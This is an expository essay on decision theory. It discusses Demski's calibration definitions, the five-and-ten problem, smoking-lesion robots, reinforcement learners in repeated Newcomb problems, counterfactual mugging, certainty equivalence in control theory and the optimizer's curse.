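Abram Demski's essay *Coherent Care* (2026), which quotes Lewis's reply, traces the disagreement to different ideas of what decision theory is for. An adviser has to help even people who misjudge themselves, but someone designing an agent has no reason to build in that misjudgement. Demski thinks the designer's view leads to a better definition of a decision problem.

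For an adviser, a problem consists of an agent's beliefs, utilities and available actions, which Demski calls a decision-point. A decision procedure is a function that returns an action for every decision-point. Demski defines a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world, meaning a record of what happened, which may depend partly on chance. The world can also depend on the procedure's actions at several decision-points, as it does when a predictor works out what an agent would do, but it cannot depend on the procedure's code.

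Under this definition, a problem is calibrated for a decision procedure if the beliefs it supplies match what actually happens when agents use that procedure. The kitten problem isn't calibrated for CDT or EDT, because all CDT agents pet the kitten and all EDT agents refrain, whether or not they are infected. Demski calls it "deeply unfair" to misdescribe a problem to an agent and still expect the right answer.

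Newcomb's problem is easier to repair than the kitten problem. The 2015 version is also miscalibrated, since it gives the box a 50% chance of being full, while an EDT agent would find it full 99% of the time and a CDT agent 1% of the time. But the predictor examines whatever decision procedure the theorist gives the agent, so the link between choice and contents holds for every procedure. The theorist can therefore correct the overall probability of a full box without changing either agent's choice. The kitten problem has no similar mechanism to keep infected agents petting 80% of the time once the theorist has changed how they decide.

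*Coherent Care* gives two definitions of calibration, which differ when the predictor imagines situations that never happen. One example is the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large box only if the agent would leave the small one after seeing that the large one is full.

- Observation calibration requires the agent's beliefs to equal the true probabilities given what it observes. The requirement lapses for observations that have probability zero. A CDT agent would take both boxes, so it never sees the large box full, and what it would believe on seeing a full box doesn't count against the problem.
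- Subjective-state calibration requires the agent's beliefs to be right across all the occasions on which the problem consults it with those beliefs, including occasions that the predictor only imagines. When the predictor considers what a CDT agent would do on seeing a full box, the imagined agent believes the box is full and the real box is empty. The problem therefore fails the test.

To meet this definition, the imagined agent can believe only that the large box appears full, and it must assign the right probability to existing only in the predictor's imagination. Even a CDT agent then has a reason to leave the small box, because if the agent is imaginary, its choice causes the predictor to fill the real large box. Neal's argument about conscious simulations uses the same reasoning. Demski dislikes that the definition requires somebody to decide how to count real and imagined occasions,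 which requires a theory of how to reason about one's own existence.

The definitions favour different decision theories. Under updateless decision theory, the agent chooses in advance the policy that does best on average, and keeps to it even when an observation makes another action look better. According to Demski, this procedure is optimal for any observation-calibrated problem. Subjective-state calibration favours theories that update on observations, because it ensures that the agent has the information it needs at the time. Two theorists who both require accurate beliefs can therefore disagree about which beliefs are accurate, and this affects which decision theory comes out better. A drawback of updateless decision theory is that it needs the beliefs the agent had before it observed anything, which the problem doesn't supply.

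Demski allows a theorist to criticise a procedure using any problem that is calibrated for it, and to compare two procedures using any problem calibrated for both. If a problem isn't calibrated for a procedure, Demski usually counts this in the procedure's favour, because an agent cannot make a mistake in a situation it will never face. By this standard, the kitten problem is not evidence against EDT, but a corrected version of Newcomb's problem can still count against CDT.

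Demski says the rule has exceptions, and the transparent boxes suggest why. A CDT agent never faces a full large box, so it can't be faulted for a choice made in front of one, but it misses out on a million dollars because of how it would choose there. Demski and Garrabrant mention an agent that resolves to do the opposite of whatever a predictor says it will do. No accurate predictor can announce a prediction to such an agent, so the agent avoids every problem that begins with an announcement. This is an advantage only if the situations it avoids are bad ones.

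### Actions the agent will never take

Strict calibration brings back the difficulty that Soares and Fallenstein raised for EDT, which cannot evaluate an action that the agent is certain not to take. The 2015 paper avoids this by requiring the model to give every action positive probability, even though its agents are deterministic. This requirement matters for EDT because its evaluation of an action the agent won't take then depends entirely on how the model divides up a probability that should be zero.

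*Coherent Care* considers three remedies. EDT could refuse to take any action that has probability zero, but a problem could then force it into a bad action by giving all the others probability zero. The theorist could require calibration only for propositions other than actions, and also require correct probabilities conditional on each action. This leaves open what makes a conditional probability correct when the action never happens. Or the theorist could give the agent a "trembling hand", so that it occasionally takes each action by accident, and see what happens as the accidents become rarer. Demski thinks this is a good option, partly because it resembles how an agent learns from experience.

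But an action may have different consequences when it is an accident. Consider an EDT agent that one-boxes, and a predictor that foresees the agent's settled choice but not its slips. On the rare occasions when the agent takes both boxes by accident, the opaque box is still full 99% of the time. In the agent's model, which is accurate, two-boxing is therefore worth $991,000 and one-boxing $990,000. The agent switches to two-boxing, the predictor foresees the switch, and the agent ends up with about $11,000. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar trap for an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. The agent might get away with an occasional random theft, but it would not be hired if it had a settled willingness to steal.

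Accidents can also make a good action look bad, as in the cosmic-ray case. Demski and Garrabrant give a version with two paths. Suppose the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10, and damage from cosmic rays subtracts 50. If an EDT agent believes it goes right only when damaged, it values going right at 10 − 50 = −40. So it goes left, which keeps its belief true.

An EDT agent that normally went right would have equally accurate beliefs. Going right would not be a sign of damage for it, and it would get 10 instead of 5. Both models satisfy the accuracy assumption, because each is true of the agent that has it. A CDT agent goes right because it ignores what its action reveals about damage and finds that the right path is worth 5 more.

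Some philosophers would leave out the self-forecast because they think people cannot sensibly assign probabilities to an act while deliberating about it. The model would then contain no action factors that could be wrong. CDT could manage without them, but EDT would need the probability of each hidden state given each action to be supplied directly. In *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, Herrmann (2023) looks for a middle course, where an agent regards something as under its control if its probabilities for that thing follow its preferences. By this test, the agent in the kitten problem hardly regards petting as under its control, because its model makes petting and refraining equally likely even though EDT rates one at −7 and the other at −2.

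### The five-and-ten problem

Self-knowledge causes trouble even for an agent that uses no probabilities. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant work through, an agent must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent is a program that knows its own code and the code of its world, and the world pays out whichever bill the agent takes. Before it acts, the agent spends a long time searching for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, and otherwise it takes the 10.

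One would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the 10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the 5. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent will find it, see that 5 is greater than 0, and take the 5.
2. The world then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the 10. In formal logic, any statement that begins "if I take the 10" is therefore true, so the second half of P is true as well.
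4. A proof of P would thus make P true, and the agent can prove this about itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

So the proof exists, and the agent finds it and takes the smaller bill. It has made no false inference, and P is true. The agent rejects the 10 because it has proved that taking the 10 would be worthless, and the proof works only because the agent rejects the 10.

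Having the agent look for short proofs first doesn't help much. In a simple world this agent would find the sensible proof and take the 10, but in a world that is harder to predict, the misleading proof may be shorter. A little uncertainty about which problem it faces doesn't help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still make the same mistake when it reasons about the case where it does. Demski and Garrabrant suggest making the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure what it will do. This resembles the safeguard for Nesov's agent, which performs any action that it proves it won't perform.

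The agent knows the code of everything, so its mistake seems to be a pure planning problem. But an outside observer can see that taking the 10 is better. According to Demski and Garrabrant, this is easy because the observer has already divided the world into an agent and a gap where a different agent could go. Demski's definition of a decision problem as a function of a procedure makes the same division. A theorist can use that function to work out what would happen if the agent chose differently, but the agent inside the problem has no such function.

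### Robots that don't know what they like

Calibration can rescue EDT from the kitten problem, so Demski looked for a similar problem in which the agents' beliefs would be right. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, an earlier essay, there are robots that love smoking and robots that don't. A hunter has the serial numbers of all the smoke-lovers and destroys every one of them, whether it smokes or not. The payoffs are:

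| | Hunter destroys it | Hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover refrains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot refrains | −100 | 0 |

Each robot has an epistemic module, which holds its model of the world, and a decision module, which combines that model with the robot's utilities to choose an action. The epistemic module has no access to the utilities or to the decision module's workings. The robot therefore doesn't know its own utilities and can learn about them only from its actions, so the tickle defence does not apply.

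Suppose the robots follow EDT and occasionally smoke at random. If smoke-lovers smoked no more often than the others, smoking would not be evidence of anything, so the smoke-lovers would smoke. If they always smoked and the others almost never did, smoking would be a sure sign of destruction and refraining a sign of safety, so the smoke-lovers would refrain. They must therefore smoke at a rate somewhere between these two cases.

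A commenter on the essay worked out where. Let *n* be the share of robots that love smoking and *p* the share of smoke-lovers that smoke, and ignore the rare random cases. Every robot that smokes is then a smoke-lover, so a smoke-lover values smoking at −90. Among robots that refrain, the share that are smoke-lovers is (n − pn)/(1 − pn), so it values refraining at −100 times this. The two values are equal when

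90(1 − pn) = 100(n − pn), which gives p = 10 − 9/n.

With *n* = 0.95, for example, about 53% of smoke-lovers smoke. The formula applies only if *n* is above 0.9, since *p* would otherwise be negative. Below that, smoke-lovers smoke only slightly more often than the random rate. With equal numbers of each type, as in Demski's original story, they smoke at 1.5 times the random rate. The kitten problem has the same threshold for slips, because in both problems the pleasure is a tenth of the harm.

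These robots have accurate beliefs about how often each type smokes and what happens to that type. Yet the smoke-lovers mostly give up 10 units of pleasure to avoid evidence of a fate they cannot change. CDT smoke-lovers would all smoke and be 10 units better off. Demski argues that choosing a policy in advance wouldn't help, and concludes that the case seems to require CDT. He concedes that the robots are "simply a bad agent design", and that the conclusion may depend on the particular way they are ignorant of themselves.

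Another commenter used the same design against CDT. In this version the robots don't mind being destroyed, and refraining is always worth 0. For a smoke-lover, smoking is worth 10 if the hunter is going to destroy it, and −90 if it survives to suffer the after-effects. For any other robot, smoking is worth −100. Half the robots are smoke-lovers, and the hunter still destroys them all. A CDT smoke-lover gives itself a probability of 0.5 of being one, so it values smoking at

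0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40,

and refrains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers ever have a reason to smoke. If it smokes, it must be one, and the hunter will destroy it, so smoking is worth 10. It smokes, and gets 10 more than the CDT robot.

A reply to this comment defends CDT with an equivalent story about a magic sword that guides good people to heroic deeds and makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives. A good person who doesn't know that they are good, and who believes that most people are evil, would be sensible to leave the sword alone. They might infer that they are good from a warm feeling at the thought of holding it, but the robots have no such feelings. On this view, the CDT robot decides correctly with the information it has, and the EDT robot wins by getting information from its own action that it was designed not to have.

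The commenter who proposed the counterexample blames the way the robots combine their modules. A smoke-lover calculates the probability that it is some other kind of robot, then multiplies that probability by a smoke-lover's utility. It could instead use the other robot's utility. Every robot would then assign the same value to each action, so smoking would no longer be evidence of a robot's kind. In Demski's original problem, with equal numbers of each kind, smoking would be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and refraining 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50, so all the robots would smoke, including the half that prefer not to.

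## Whether the model can be taken as given

The robots in Demski's story form their beliefs in one module and choose their actions in another. Decision theorists make a similar division when they give an agent a finished model and ask what it should do. In a comment on Finnveden's essay *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy called this approach confused. Kosoy was criticising both academic philosophers and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group behind functional decision theory. The objection runs as follows:

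1. Realistic agents have to learn everything they know. If an agent believes that a predictor is almost always right, it must have got that belief from somewhere.
2. A kind of model is meaningful only if it comes with an algorithm for learning models of that kind.
3. A theorist therefore cannot pick a kind of model, such as a causal graph, ignore how an agent would learn one, and go straight to what the agent should do with it.

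A defender of the accuracy assumption can accept step 1 and reply that the agent did its learning before the problem began. Step 2 is harder to answer. A CDT agent takes both boxes on the original model of Newcomb's problem and one box on the merged model, so a theorist who supplies the model in effect chooses CDT's answer. Kosoy would ask which model a learning agent would end up with. The objection damages FDT most, because nobody can yet explain how an agent could learn a graph of logical dependence.

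### Newcomb's problem, repeated

Learning usually takes many trials, so Kosoy considers an agent that meets the predictor repeatedly and uses reinforcement learning, adjusting its behaviour in response to rewards. A very simple learner of this kind records the average payout of each action, usually takes the action with the higher average, and occasionally tries the other. If the predictor foresees each choice with a 1% error rate, one-boxing pays $990,000 on average and two-boxing pays $11,000, so the learner soon takes one box in nearly every round.

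Kosoy notes that a reinforcement learner looks like a CDT agent, because in its picture of the world its actions affect later observations and nothing affects its actions. It still one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because it comes to believe that taking one box causes the money to appear. This belief is physically false, but it matches the merged model.

Finnveden replied that such learners follow EDT. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, supports this by showing that an agent which repeats whatever brought high rewards in similar problems comes to act as EDT recommends. Kosoy and Finnveden can both be right, since CDT and action-evidential EDT agree on the merged model. Consistent with this, an early experiment in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) found that unmodified reinforcement learners learned the actions with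 the highest expected utility in versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

The same simple learner would also pet the kitten. Suppose that half of all rounds begin with an infection, and that the infection does not influence what the learner does. Petting then averages −4 and refraining −5, the same values that CDT gave them. The learner's record covers only its own behaviour, so it does not contain the statistic that misled the EDT agent in the 2015 paper. The learner therefore makes both of the choices that Everitt and colleagues count as winning, without being given a causal graph.

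### Predictors that read the policy

Kosoy claimed that any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing in the repeated Newcomb's problem. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, prove that this is false for some predictors. They study environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions, where a policy can be random, such as one-boxing 90% of the time.

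Their practical example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, without other drivers knowing which. The results of this trial may favour careful driving. But once many self-driving cars drive carefully, people learn that they rarely take risks and start to cut them off. Careful driving is then slower than in the trial and loses some of its safety benefit.

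In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability *p*. The predictor knows *p* but doesn't know which action the agent will happen to take this time. One-boxing is therefore worth 10p and two-boxing is worth 10p + 5, and the agent's average reward is

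p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is always to one-box. But under any given policy, two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing. A learner that scores actions will detect this difference each time it experiments.

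Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. In this problem, the only such policy is to always two-box. They consider value-based learners, which estimate the future reward of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy must be strongly ratifiable. Several standard algorithms meet this condition, provided they keep trying every action and the environment responds smoothly to changes in the policy. So if one of these algorithms settles on a policy in this problem, it settles on two-boxing and earns 5 per round instead of 10.

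A learner that stops experimenting can settle on one-boxing because it never learns that two-boxing would have given a reward of 15. Bell and colleagues call such a policy weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions it takes have equal value. This is a poor defence of Kosoy's claim, since the policy of always two-boxing is also weakly ratifiable.

The theorem is about learners whose policies converge, and some never do. Consider a learner that compares average payouts and tries its less favoured action in 1% of rounds. If it starts by one-boxing, its average for that action will be about 10. When it first tries two-boxing, it will probably get 15, so it switches. The predictor sees the new policy and leaves the box empty, so two-boxing now yields 5, and after a couple of rounds the learner switches back. Later trials of two-boxing set off the same sequence. The policy never converges,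 but the learner one-boxes in about 98% of rounds. This is within the limits that Bell and colleagues prove on how often a learner can take each action. If the same learner starts by two-boxing, however, it keeps that policy, because when it occasionally tries one-boxing, it nearly always finds the box empty.

In other problems, a learner can be unable to settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the best policy, and the only strongly ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability one half. A learner that always favours one action can never adopt this policy.

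### What the predictor responds to

Bell and colleagues say that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the action itself, and the agent cannot randomise in a way that surprises the predictor. In that case, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and Kosoy's claim holds. Kosoy had already seen part of the difficulty in 2019, in the discussion under Finnveden's essay. Kosoy said there that a perfect predictor must either face a deterministic agent or have access to the agent's random bits, and that an agent would struggle to discover that a predictor was responding to the agent's probabilities.

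A predictor might instead learn from the agent's past choices, for example by expecting it to repeat its last one. Taking one box now would then cost the agent $1,000 and put $1,000,000 in the box next time. If the agent values a dollar in the next round at γ dollars today, it should one-box whenever 1,000,000γ > 1,000, or γ > 0.001. One-boxing now causes the later payout, so even a CDT agent that understands the arrangement will one-box. A learner that scores only immediate payouts will again find that two-boxing pays more. Kosoy expects far-sighted learners to one-box against this kind of predictor, and to two-box against one that analyses their source code and ignores what they do.

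If the predictor is learning at the same time as the agent, the usual guarantees may not apply. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) explains that a standard convergence theorem assumes the other agents' behaviour stays fixed, which is false when everyone is learning. An agent's stored experience then describes how its opponents used to behave.

One remedy is to score whole policies instead of actions. In the table, a learner that tried each value of *p* for long enough would find that its average reward rises with *p*, and would then one-box every time. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners of this kind converge to the best policy among those they consider, but say it is not yet clear how practical the approach is.

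Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a different kind of learner, an agent that considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward. The agent must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must test it by taking the recommended action. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of those promised. Against a perfect predictor, an agent that tests the hypothesis "take one box and get $1,000,000" always gets the promised reward, so it must average at least that much in the long run. If it tests a hypothesis that promises $1,001,000 for taking both boxes, it gets only $1,000.

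They reject the more usual standard for learners, minimising regret, which is the gap between the agent's reward and the reward of the best available action. In one of their examples, an agent that one-boxes with probability p receives 1/4 + p/2 when it one-boxes and p/4 more when it two-boxes. Its average regret is p²/4, so an agent that minimises regret never one-boxes and receives 1/4, although it could have received 3/4 by always one-boxing. Measuring regret requires deciding whether the prediction stays fixed when the action changes, which is what CDT and EDT disagree about. Studying learning therefore doesn't remove the need for a decision theory, because a standard for good learning can itself favour one decision theory over another.

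A more recent paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), tests an agent built on a framework that Kosoy helped to develop. In Newcomb's problem, with 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one, the agent one-boxes whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, which is the best policy. But Aryal and colleagues give the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and say that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". The result is about what an agent should do with a model of the predictor, and is not evidence that the agent could have learned one.

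### Counterfactual mugging

Some problems depend on a fact that the agent may be unable to learn from experience. In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid $100 on tails. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for the $100. The agent hears about the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average, but an agent that pays once the coin has landed tails loses $100.

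Kosoy doubts that any agent could learn the crucial premise, that the predictor's behaviour on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails. The coin lands only one way in each round, so the agent never sees what would have happened if it had landed the other way. If the game is repeated, though, an agent that paid for many rounds and then refused for many rounds could notice that the gifts had stopped. But the same record would fit a predictor that rewards past payments, so it would not establish the premise.

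Kosoy would fix this by letting the agent commit before the coin lands. Rounds then average $4,950 when it commits to paying and $0 when it doesn't, a difference an ordinary learner can discover. Kosoy doesn't conclude that every sophisticated agent needs this ability, and is not convinced that counterfactual mugging is one of the "fair" problems such an agent should be able to solve. An agent that suspected it lived in a world with such problems might build a successor that could make commitments.

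Demski worried that an agent would make foolish commitments before it knew much about the world, and suffer from them forever. Kosoy replied that commitments should expire, perhaps after a period the agent chooses. Demski thought this would usually work but wanted a principle for choosing the period.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that a decision rule isn't at fault if it fails only for agents that cannot commit themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this principle has surprising consequences elsewhere in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. For example, the principle would seem to excuse CDT in Newcomb's problem, since a CDT agent will pay for a contract that makes it one-box. Kosoy's doubt about counterfactual mugging is that the agent could never have learned the rules, so it doesn't depend on this principle.

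### Weak predictors and single encounters

Demski agreed with Kosoy that decision theory should not be separated from learning, but they disagreed about which problems a learner should be able to solve. Much of their exchange concerned "agent simulates predictor", a problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can work out the prediction before it chooses, so the contents of the opaque box look like a settled fact and it takes both boxes. A predictor that can anticipate this leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent ends up with less money because of its extra computing power.

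Demski suspected that a learner might settle on two-boxing here or never settle. While it two-boxes, a model on which one-boxing would bring the million looks attractive, but once it one-boxes, a model on which it can safely take both boxes looks even better. The learner that experiments 1% of the time behaves much like this.

Kosoy answered that a far-sighted agent will one-box if the predictor learns from its choices. Demski then supposed that the encounters are so far apart, and the agent discounts the future so steeply, that a full box next time isn't worth $1,000 now. If the discount factor γ between encounters is 0.0005, for instance, taking one box costs $1,000 and brings a future benefit worth only $500 to the agent. This agent two-boxes every time, although it would be glad to have been a predictable one-boxer. Kosoy saw no mistake in this, since the agent gets what it prefers, and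 Demski agreed as long as the predictor's first guess doesn't depend on the agent.

Demski's stronger case was an encounter that the agent expects to be its last. Concern for the future gives it no reason to one-box, and even a weak predictor can foresee this. If everyone knows when the last encounter will be, the problem affects earlier rounds too. The agent will two-box in the last round regardless, so one-boxing in the round before gains it nothing, and the same reasoning applies to many earlier rounds.

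Kosoy asked how the agent could know that a predictor would be right about it at their first meeting. If the agent has already met many other predictors, it will have learned that one-boxing causes predictors to fill the box. Kosoy also doubted that a predictor could be both much weaker than the agent and reliable, since the agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite. Demski replied that the agent could do this but has no reason to.

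Kosoy jokingly described a weak predictor as a one-line program that always defects, with a comment in its code that it does so only because it knows the other player will defect. No agent should try to win such a program's cooperation. Demski accepted that some predictors are too weak to matter, and was willing to judge agents by versions of these problems that an agent can learn.

Demski's most constructive suggestion was that an agent can learn by reasoning about similar cases before it has met any predictor. Suppose the agent and the predictor have each other's source code and some time to think. The agent first spends some of its time on smaller practice problems of the same kind, and tries to do as well as it can on each one separately. It may notice that it does better when it decides early, while a slow predictor can still follow its reasoning. It can then decide early to one-box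 in the real problem. If it notices too late, two-boxing is probably the best it can do.

Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and described a version that an agent could learn from repeated play. The predictor simulates the agent, and succeeds as long as the agent doesn't run any program that needs more computing power than the predictor has. The agent can learn that the predictor will cooperate if the agent avoids such programs and cooperates too, so it does well by choosing not to use all of its own computing power.

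This brings them close together on weak predictors and weakens the case for requiring repeated encounters. If an agent can learn from imagined practice problems, it can learn how to handle Newcomb's problem before it first faces it. But practice teaches it only what follows from a description of the problem, so it still needs some reason to think the description is true.

### The case for a given model

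People often face one-off decisions that someone else has described to them. A patient deciding whether to have an operation may rely entirely on a surgeon's account of the risks. The patient needs to know how to act on those figures, and a decision theory can provide that without explaining how the surgeon obtained them.

Neal defends this reading of Newcomb's problem. By Neal's definition, participants believe they know the whole set-up, including the predictor's accuracy, and their evidence is strong enough to ignore the possibility of error. They also care only about the money from a single round. This probably means that nobody can take part twice, since a participant who expected another round would have a reason to build a reputation. On this view, Kosoy's repeated game is a different problem, and a learner's success in it doesn't show that one-boxing is right in a single-round game.

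Neal still has to explain where the participants' beliefs come from. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has challenged those who rely on Newcomb's problem, asking them to describe a case in full, including how a rational person could have the required probabilities. Neal answers with the predictor that relies on statistical patterns, which it can get from records of how similar people chose. Participants can then learn the predictor's accuracy from other people's rounds, much as the patient benefits from the records of earlier patients. So even if an agent has to learn what it knows, it doesn't need to make the same choice repeatedly to do so.

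How the predictor gets its accuracy can matter even in a single round. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant is one, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. The 99% figure may be correct for contestants in general, but it is badly wrong as her own chance of finding a million if she one-boxes. A theorist who gave her only the overall accuracy would leave out the fact that settles her decision.

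Chris Leong, commenting on Finnveden's essay, offered a more modest defence. He argued that people can use a model that separates learning from deciding without believing that the two are really separate, just as they can use calculus, which treats space as infinitely divisible, to find the volume of a sphere without believing that space is really like that. The separation only has to be a good enough approximation for the problem at hand.

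Sjölander's framework makes it easier to see when the model can be taken as given. It has separate variables for an agent's model and its decision theory, and Sjölander evaluates a decision theory by imagining that everyone in a population had to follow it, perhaps because of education or government policy. Taking the model as given seems a safe approximation for the patient, because the surgeon's figures come from other people's operations and don't depend on how this patient makes decisions. The approximation fails for a learner whose predictor reads its policy. If that learner starts scoring policies instead of actions, the predictor fills the box more often, and the learner's old record of what each action pays is no longer accurate.

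## How planning interacts with errors in the model

The surgeon's figures are estimates, and the simplest way for a patient to use them is to plan as if they were exact. Control theorists have proved that this is also the best way for one class of problems. Outside that class, an agent can do badly by treating even the best possible estimates as exact.

### When an estimate can stand in for the truth

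Suppose a controller wants to keep a room at its target temperature. Let *x* be how far the room is from the target, and *u* the adjustment the controller makes. The next deviation is x + u plus a random draught with mean zero and variance σ², and the cost is the square of that deviation. The thermometer is imperfect, so the controller has only an estimate x̂, with error variance s². The expected cost is

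(x̂ + u)² + s² + σ².

The uncertainty adds s² + σ² whatever the controller does, so the best adjustment is u = −x̂, the same as it would be if x̂ were exactly right.

Economists call this property certainty equivalence. Herbert Simon established it for multi-period plans in 1956, as did Theil (1957) in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an online economics lecture, breaks the method into two steps. The agent first works out the best plan as if it knew the future, then replaces the unknown values with its best forecasts. The planning step depends only on what the agent wants and how its actions work, and the forecasting step depends only on the environment.

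In the lecture's example, the next state is 0.9 times the current one plus the action plus noise with standard deviation σ. The loss in each period is the square of the state plus the square of the action, and the discount factor is 0.95. The best action is about −0.52 times the current state at every noise level, although noise adds about 28σ² to the total expected loss.

When the agent cannot observe the state directly, engineers use a related result, the separation principle, to design the estimator and the controller independently and then connect them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) proves it by splitting the expected cost into a part that no controller can change and a squared term that is zero when the controller treats the estimate as the true state. The room example has the same structure. The split works only because the controller's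 actions don't affect how accurate the estimates are.

Van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, set out the conditions for the standard case:

- The next state and each measurement are linear functions of the current state and action, plus noise.
- The initial state and the noise terms are independent and normally distributed.
- The cost is quadratic in the state and the action.
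- The agent knows all the coefficients and the statistics of the noise, and its actions depend only on what it has observed so far.

When these conditions hold, it is easy to tell a planning problem from a modelling error, because bad estimates come from the estimator and bad responses to good estimates come from the controller. Even then, the separation principle is hard to prove. According to *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011), some early proofs did not cover the case where a nonlinear control rule stops the signals from being normally distributed.

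Linearity strongly affects how well a controller performs when it treats its state estimate as true. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) studies bilinear systems, in which some variables multiply each other. In these systems, such a controller is sometimes optimal and sometimes not. In some cases its action is a local maximum of the cost, so any small change to the action would reduce the cost.

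### An uncertain gain

Now suppose that the agent can see the state exactly and there is no noise, but it doesn't know how strongly its actions work. The next state is x + bu, and the cost is the square of that state. The current state is x = 1, and the agent's belief about the gain *b* has mean 1 and variance 1. The expected cost of an action *u* is

E(1 + bu)² = (1 + u)² + u².

The second term is the variance of *b* multiplied by u². In the room example the uncertainty added a fixed amount to the cost, but here it adds more as the action gets larger. An agent that replaces *b* with its mean chooses u = −1 and predicts a cost of 0, but its expected cost is 1, the same as if it had done nothing. The best action is u = −0.5, with an expected cost of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

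Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, point out that controlling a linear system with unknown parameters is a nonlinear problem. The separation principle still doesn't apply if *b* is treated as a hidden part of the state, because the next state then contains the product of a hidden quantity and the action, which violates the linearity condition.

Central banks are uncertain both about future shocks and about how strongly interest rates affect the economy. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, contrasts the two using work by the economist William Brainard. Under the usual assumptions, a bank that is unsure only about future shocks should set interest rates as if its forecasts were certain. A bank that is unsure how strongly rates affect the economy (an uncertain gain) has a reason to move them less.

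The instruction to plan with the average model is ambiguous. Van de Water and Willems note that if *a* = *b*², the mean of *a* is generally not the square of the mean of *b*. Two engineers can therefore describe the same system correctly, replace every random quantity with its mean, and end up with different models.

Under their own definition, the agent instead works out what it would do for each possible value of the unknown quantities and averages those actions. This definition is unambiguous, and they prove that it gives the best action under the standard conditions, but it can give a very bad one when the gain is uncertain. Suppose *b* is 0.5 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2, so that its mean and variance are both still 1. The best action is −2 in the first case and −1/3 in the second. Their average is −5/3, which has an expected cost of about 3.2, more than three times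 the cost of doing nothing.

When an agent acts on the mean, it is hard to say whether the mistake lies in its planning or its model. Its beliefs about *b* may be perfectly accurate, and it goes wrong by using only part of them, which suggests a planning problem. But an engineer who saw only the model "b = 1" would say that the model was too simple. The engineer could even fix the agent's behaviour by making the estimate worse. With the model "b = 2", the same planner chooses −0.5, the best action. Grimm and colleagues similarly showed that the best predictor may be the wrong model to plan with.

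### The optimizer's curse

An agent that picks the best-looking of many options tends to pick one it has overrated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even if none of the agent's estimates is biased. Suppose an agent has ten options, all worth exactly 0, and its estimates have independent errors that follow a standard normal distribution. The highest estimate is 1.54 on average, so the agent expects 1.54 on average and gets 0. The average overestimate is 0.85 with three options and 0.56 with two.

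Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof for the general case. As before, let V be an option's true value and V̂ the agent's estimate of it, and let a\* be the best option and â the one that looks best. Then

V̂(â) − V(â) ≥ V̂(â) − V(a\*) ≥ V̂(a\*) − V(a\*).

The first step holds because a\* is worth at least as much as â, and the second holds because â has the highest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the last expression is zero on average, so the average overestimate of the chosen option is at least zero.

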